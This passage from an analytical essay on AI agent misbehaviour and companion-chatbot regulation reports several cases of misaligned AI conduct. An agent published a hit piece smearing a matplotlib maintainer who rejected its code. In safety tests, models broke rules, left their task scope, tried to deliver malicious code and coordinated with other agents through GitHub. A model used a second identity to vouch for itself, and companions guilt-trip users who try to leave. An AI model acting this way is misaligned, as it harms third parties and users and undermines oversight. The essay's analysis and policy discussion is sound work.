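The other case happened outside any test. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement. Willison (2026) recounts that the submission was clearly the work of an AI and answered a request the project had labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

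In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code. He had also spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to do it, so that a beginner could learn from it. An agent that does the task defeats that purpose, even if it is polite and its code is good. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making.

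It is still unclear how much of the attack was the agent's own idea. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each agent a "soul" file describing its personality, which the agent can rewrite. The standard file includes instructions to "have opinions" and to be resourceful. Shambaugh thought the agent might have taken his rejection as an attack on its purpose, or that a human might have told it to retaliate. The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to a later post by Shambaugh, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki. This person had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

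Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether a human was behind the post, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people can pass off their own malice as a machine's mistake. Both points seem right. The victim suffers the same attack either way, but preventing another one requires knowing whether a person's instructions or the model itself caused it.

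Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post attacking his character rather than to his account or the full exchange. Within a few days of that post, the news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotes from him that an AI had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error.

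Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law rely on reputations being hard to build and destroy. In the earlier example of faked warmth, reputation could sustain trust after warmth was no longer a useful sign of whom to trust. If agents can easily smear honest people and vouch for dishonest ones, as Mythos 5's second identity did, reputation becomes less useful too. In this case, reputation held up fairly well because the exchange was public, and anyone who doubted the agent's story could read all of it.

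### How often agents cheat

Attacks as serious as Mythos 5's seem to be rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from training and testing. It found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, all during hacking tests in which a mistake had left the model connected to the internet, and nothing else as severe. AISI's incident was separate, and Järviniemi and colleagues mention others involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

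This is reassuring about how often serious attacks happen, though Anthropic's first, smaller search missed one of the four. Claude also did much of the reviewing, and motivated reasoning tends to look innocent to a reader.

Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. In a July 2026 study, AISI counted a model as cheating if it left the scope of its task or broke the rules. None of the instructions told the models to cheat. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models noted that an action was against the rules, then took it anyway. AISI warned that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, because more capable models could cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect.

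More serious misbehaviour varies greatly between models. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, although Anthropic made both. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, which is some evidence that the problem is manageable, since attacks should become more common with each release if they are an unavoidable result of making agents more capable. This counts somewhat against applying Byrnes's forecast of ruthless AI to present models. However, the later models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the tests, and attacks by OpenAI's models became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

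Even an agent that rarely tries to attack outsiders can be likely to try at least once over many tasks. If it tries in 1% of tasks, as Opus 5 did in AISI's challenges, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real tasks may give agents less reason to attack outsiders than AISI's challenges did, but companies give agents far more than 100 tasks.

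A customer whose agent fakes the results of a task has a reason to switch to a more honest one, but a customer whose agent gets the task done by pressuring a stranger may be quite satisfied. Shambaugh couldn't choose which model Rathbun's operator used. Maintainers have to deal with whatever agents contact them, so a few badly behaved models can cause them trouble even if most companies' models behave well.

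Agents can also help one another misbehave, even when nobody has set them up to work together. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

Companies could separate agents that don't need to work together, and remove any agent that cheats before the others see its work. A public website such as GitHub can't easily do this, because any agent can read what another has posted there.

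### Can AI destroy an institution?

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a much broader claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), that AI undermines civic institutions such as courts, universities and the free press. They say these institutions work because the people in them develop expertise, debate decisions, answer for the results and build relationships with one another. They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people, even when it works as intended and nobody means any harm.

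The matplotlib case illustrates their point on a small scale. The beginner's task was meant to help a stranger become a skilled colleague, and a competent agent would have removed that opportunity. Agents could also wear maintainers out. Suppose a volunteer can review ten submissions a week, and ten people each send one. If agents add thirty that look just as plausible and the volunteer picks at random, on average only two or three of the people will get a reply. Some of the others will give up, and the project will lose future maintainers even though every submission was harmless.

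The strongest reply is that institutions make their own rules about AI, and the outcome depends on those rules. Matplotlib required human involvement and enforced that rule. A maintainer caught and rejected the malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted. Google DeepMind's AI mediator left groups less divided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI by its nature isolates people. Hartzog and Silbey could answer that the mediator served volunteers in an experiment, while a court or newspaper under financial pressure will be tempted to use AI in place of people. That is plausible, but the damage would then come from budgets and management as well as AI. Their essay makes an argument without measuring anything, so it can't show that destruction is the likely result.

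Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a more deliberate threat in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. A swarm is a large group of AI personas controlled by one person or organisation. Older networks of bots tended to post the same message many times, which made them easy to spot. The personas in a swarm could keep their own identities and memories, join real communities, vary what they say and adjust to people's reactions, with little human supervision. The researchers worry most about fake consensus. A swarm could make one view look like the independent opinion of thousands, and people judge what is normal or reasonable partly by how many others seem to agree. The researchers recommend constant monitoring for coordinated accounts and ways for people to prove they are human without giving up their anonymity.

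Mythos 5 used a second identity to endorse its first, which made it look as if two people agreed. The XZ Utils case shows that a handful of fake people can sway a project when they all pressure one tired volunteer.

Sceptics can apply Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about misinformation to swarms, since a thousand new accounts that nobody follows will mostly talk to each other. People also tend to trust friends and familiar sources more than strangers, and a swarm that posts enough to matter gives investigators more to detect. These are good reasons to doubt that swarms could easily swing a national election, but they are less convincing for a small forum, a local consultation or a software project, where ten messages may be most of what anyone receives.

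Software projects have an advantage over the others because someone can open a piece of code in a safe environment and see what it does, no matter how many accounts vouch for it. The outside developer did this in July. A town council that receives 300 thoughtful letters against a new hostel has no such test. It would have to find out how many of the letters came from real people before it could learn what residents think.

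## Laws on AI that imitates human emotion

A law requiring AI to identify itself would help that council only if whoever sent the letters obeyed it. Companies that sell chatbots openly are easier to regulate. China, California and the European Union all require some of these companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. Their laws differ much more on what an AI may do to users who already know this.

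### China's rules on companionship

In April 2026, five Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on AI that imitates people. The rules took effect on 15 July and apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of talking and provides continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, office assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they provide no such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated the full text into Japanese.

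Providers may not pander to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm users' interests. They also may not make it a goal of the service to replace human company, control users' minds or get them addicted. This last ban directly addresses step 3 of the argument, which concerns goals that manipulation can serve.

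Providers must also tell all users that they are dealing with AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been chatting. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI.

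If a user seems suicidal or is about to lose a lot of money, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This could help a man who tells his AI companion about a cryptocurrency platform, unaware that the new girlfriend who recommended it is scamming him. But a provider can respond to distress only if it looks for it. An earlier draft, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final text drops that requirement, but providers will probably still have to do much the same thing, so rules meant to protect people from software that reads their feelings also rely on such software.

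The fines under China's rules are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the higher figure at about $30,000. But regulators can also shut a service down, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

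The largest companies acted before regulators could fine anyone. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Qwen, with about 166 million, shut down user-created characters, while smaller companion apps kept running. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, sent its users to a separate companion app, Maoxiang. Maoxiang's mode for minors has only four characters left: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. But the mode is not on by default, and children can register with an adult's phone number.

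### California's law and its missing clause

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) in October 2025. The law applies to operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some video game characters and voice assistants, and bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

Operators must say that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report annually how often they referred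 users to crisis services.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator's failure to disclose injured 1,000 people once each, the operator would owe them at least $1 million, over 30 times the largest Chinese fine. But those people would first have to find out about the violation, go to court and prove that it injured them.

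According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more, or from rewarding people at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that version. The final law contains neither requirement, so it regulates what a companion tells users about itself and about suicide but does little to reduce operators' commercial incentive to manipulate users.

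California has since added protections for children. A law signed in September 2026 requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Laws signed that month also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

American enforcement has mostly come from outside laws like SB 243. The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine began before SB 243 became law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they check the safety of their AI companions, but Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or penalty.

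### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has no special category for AI companions, but Article 5 bans some uses of AI in any product. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes its ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that a practice must meet every condition of a ban to be prohibited.

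The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. This matters for companion apps that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone designed the apps to do this.

The ban has applied since February 2025, and Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover. A separate provision, Article 50, requires developers to ensure people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. The €5 million fine against Replika described in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) came from Italy under EU privacy law, not the AI Act, and was partly over age checks.

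### A guilty goodbye under each law

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tells her AI companion at midnight that she is going to bed. It replies that it will lie awake wondering what it did wrong, and she stays another minute to comfort it.

| | China | California (SB 243) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI | Always | If people might think it human, and always to known minors | Unless obvious |
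| Regular reminders | Every two hours, for everyone | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| User at risk of suicide | Intervene and alert a contact | Refer to a crisis service | No set procedure |
| Leaving a chat | Provider must not obstruct | No rule | No specific rule |
| Highest penalty | 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, through private lawsuits | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
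| The guilty goodbye | Probably banned | Not covered | Banned only if significant harm is likely |

In China, when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the AI provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to hold the user back. A company might argue that the rule doesn't apply when a user says "I'm going to bed", because that is not a keyword. Xin Yanyan's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) lists chatbots that make departing users feel guilty among the dangers that call for regulation.

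SB 243 has no rules about what a companion chatbot says when a user tries to leave a conversation. It requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours, but it does not stop the chatbot from begging them to stay. Oregon and Washington go further for minors. Just Security reports that their laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover messages in which a chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

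In Europe, the woman's lost minute is not significant harm. She would have a better case if the companion did this every night and she lost her job through lack of sleep, though she would need to show that the messages were responsible. Requiring significant harm keeps the ban from covering every pushy advertisement, but it also makes small harms to many people hard to punish. If a million users each lose a minute, they lose nearly two years in total, though each user has only a weak complaint. The ban does mention the behaviour of groups, so a regulator could try to argue that the combined loss is significant.

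### Does it help to know that it is AI?

All three approaches assume that people are safer when they know they are talking to a machine. Replies feel less empathetic when they are labeled as AI, an effect psychologists call the "AI penalty". APS Observer describes research by Anat Perry in which many people preferred the human even when the words were identical.

Labels seem to do less to reduce AI's influence. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed participants just as much when they believed an AI had written it, and the voters whose views shifted in Hause Lin's study knew they were talking to an AI. Labels may therefore serve lonely users poorly, by removing some of the comfort and leaving most of the influence.

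A rule requiring AI to disclose that it is software would help more where its influence depends on passing for human. The WhatsApp "friend" that persuaded people to install an app would probably have found that harder if it had said it was software.

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human mostly tell users something they already know. A reminder might help a man who has come to believe that his chatbot is a trapped spirit, but it might only hurt a widower who has built a companion that talks like his wife. These are guesses, because none of the companion trials described earlier tested reminders. China's two-hour reminder concerns time, while California's tells minors to take a break and reminds them that the chatbot is not human. Researchers could randomly assign users to a reminder about time, a reminder that the chatbot is not human, or neither, and compare their loneliness after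 a few months.

Many heavy users will also never see these reminders. Someone who chats with a companion for 90 minutes every evening spends more than ten hours a week on it but never reaches either limit.

### Suleyman against the illusion

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants companies to do much more than label their products. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* (*Nature*, 2026), he warns about "seemingly conscious AI", which behaves as if it had an inner life. He begins with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where one agent complains about its embarrassing forgetfulness and another wonders whether to rebel against a human who makes it write fake reviews. He thinks these agents are imitating the human dramas in their training data and feel nothing.

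Suleyman says that developers deliberately create the illusion by giving AI emotional language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, and replies that encourage trust and attachment. He expects many people to conclude that their AI agents are suffering and to demand rights for them, which would split society between those who agree and those who want to put humans first.

He therefore wants developers to remove the illusion. He thinks an AI should regularly remind users, through how it behaves, that it is not sentient, and should never say that it suffers or wants to be free of human control. He would deny AI agents legal personhood and any part in elections, and thinks they should have "no more rights or freedoms than my laptop". He hopes to achieve this through industry standards as well as national laws.

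Suleyman worries that we will care about AI, while Graziano worries that AI won't care about us. Both can happen at once, as in the guilty goodbye, which works by making a woman feel sorry for software that, as far as anyone knows, does not miss her.

Suleyman's ban on claims of suffering would probably stop that message, but it would not stop a chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to say. That hint kept people longest in the farewell study, and it involves no claim to feelings. The ban would not stop flattery either, since a chatbot can tell a man that he owes his sister no apology while reminding him in every sentence that it is a machine.

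Suleyman is also more certain than the evidence allows that AI has no inner life. The emotion patterns in Claude don't show that it feels anything, but nobody has shown that no AI ever will. If an AI did suffer, his rule would make it deny that, and might teach it to hide its internal states, as Anthropic has warned. Suleyman could answer that we shouldn't trust a company that profits from a machine's pleas to tell us whether they are sincere. That is a good reason to forbid pleas that keep customers online, but a weaker reason to make every AI give the same answer to a question that philosophers haven't settled.

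### Schneier and Sanders on the companies

Others would start with the companies. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders argue that people often blame AI for what markets do with it. They imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. With the same assistant, the doctor could spend that time listening to patients, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and fire four of her colleagues.

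They mostly propose general remedies: stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on profits, and a legal duty for companies to consider people other than their majority shareholders. They also point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good. They think that pausing AI research or having the government screen the most advanced models would not address the social problems.

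Flattery is hard to classify under this scheme. Schneier and Sanders count it as a technological problem, but they also say that companies choose to train models that please users. The GPT-4o update supports both descriptions, since its training signal and the decision to release it both contributed to the flattery.

More competition might not help much. Flourish's clean record suggests that customers could leave a manipulative companion for a better one, but many people like some flattery, so companies might compete to supply it. Someone who has talked to the same companion for two years also can't easily take it to another company. China's rules make this slightly easier by giving users the right to copy their chat records.

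Two other legal ideas fit the sociopathy worry better, though Schneier and Sanders don't propose them in this essay. One is a duty of loyalty, like a lawyer's to a client. A court would ask whose interests the guilty goodbye served, and the company would struggle to answer. The other is liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, giving it a reason to look for harm early. Both put the obligation to care on people who can lose money, without requiring a judge to decide whether the AI feels anything. However, a duty of loyalty to the user would do little for other people, such as the user's sister, who may be waiting for an apology.

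Rules about what an AI product does can also change how companies behave. Most of China's rules concern the product, but Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), expects them to turn companies away from maximising engagement. The rule on leaving a chat is probably the best part of the three laws for dealing with manipulation, because an inspector can test it without having to prove a motive. The inspector can say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that try to keep the user talking, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

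### What regulation could cost

Rules on AI companions can take away something people value. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. According to Just Security, other users lost characters modelled on dead relatives, with only ten days' notice. The rules did not ban such characters for adults and even encourage companions for the elderly. The companies seem to have found it safer to remove the feature than to work out how to comply. A longer transition or a clearer definition of what was illegal might have spared users some of this grief.

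Such a definition is hard to write. Just Security notes that the Chinese rules let providers decide what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and that a writing assistant can gradually become a confidant. Dong and Wang (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, wanted lawmakers to combine a general definition with a list of examples. They submitted their article before the final text came out. "Excessive" pandering is even vaguer, since pandering includes ordinary flattery that few people would want regulated, such as telling a friend that a bad haircut suits them.

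Some Chinese firms warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). In the United States, technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some key products, McQue reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

Free speech is another obstacle in the United States. The trade group NetChoice has asked a federal court to strike down a California law that will soon require mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* quotes NetChoice's argument that the state may not force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. A similar argument could threaten compulsory reminders on chatbots, though a plain statement that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend than a disputed health warning,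 because it is true and short.

In China, the danger to free speech is more direct. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans companions from producing content that goes against "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the authorities' term for unwelcome accounts of the Communist Party's past. A companion that has to monitor users for signs of despair could also be used to detect dissent. Other countries could copy the rule on leaving a chat without copying the rest.

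No version of these laws will reach everyone. Schneier and Sanders point out that Chinese developers give away models that can run on a personal computer. Someone who downloads one and turns it into a companion has no provider to send reminders, check his age or call his emergency contact. Latham & Watkins think the Chinese rules probably don't cover services based abroad. For now, most people use a few large apps, which regulators and app stores can reach. But fraudsters can download the same models, and they are unlikely to obey a law requiring them to disclose that they are using AI.
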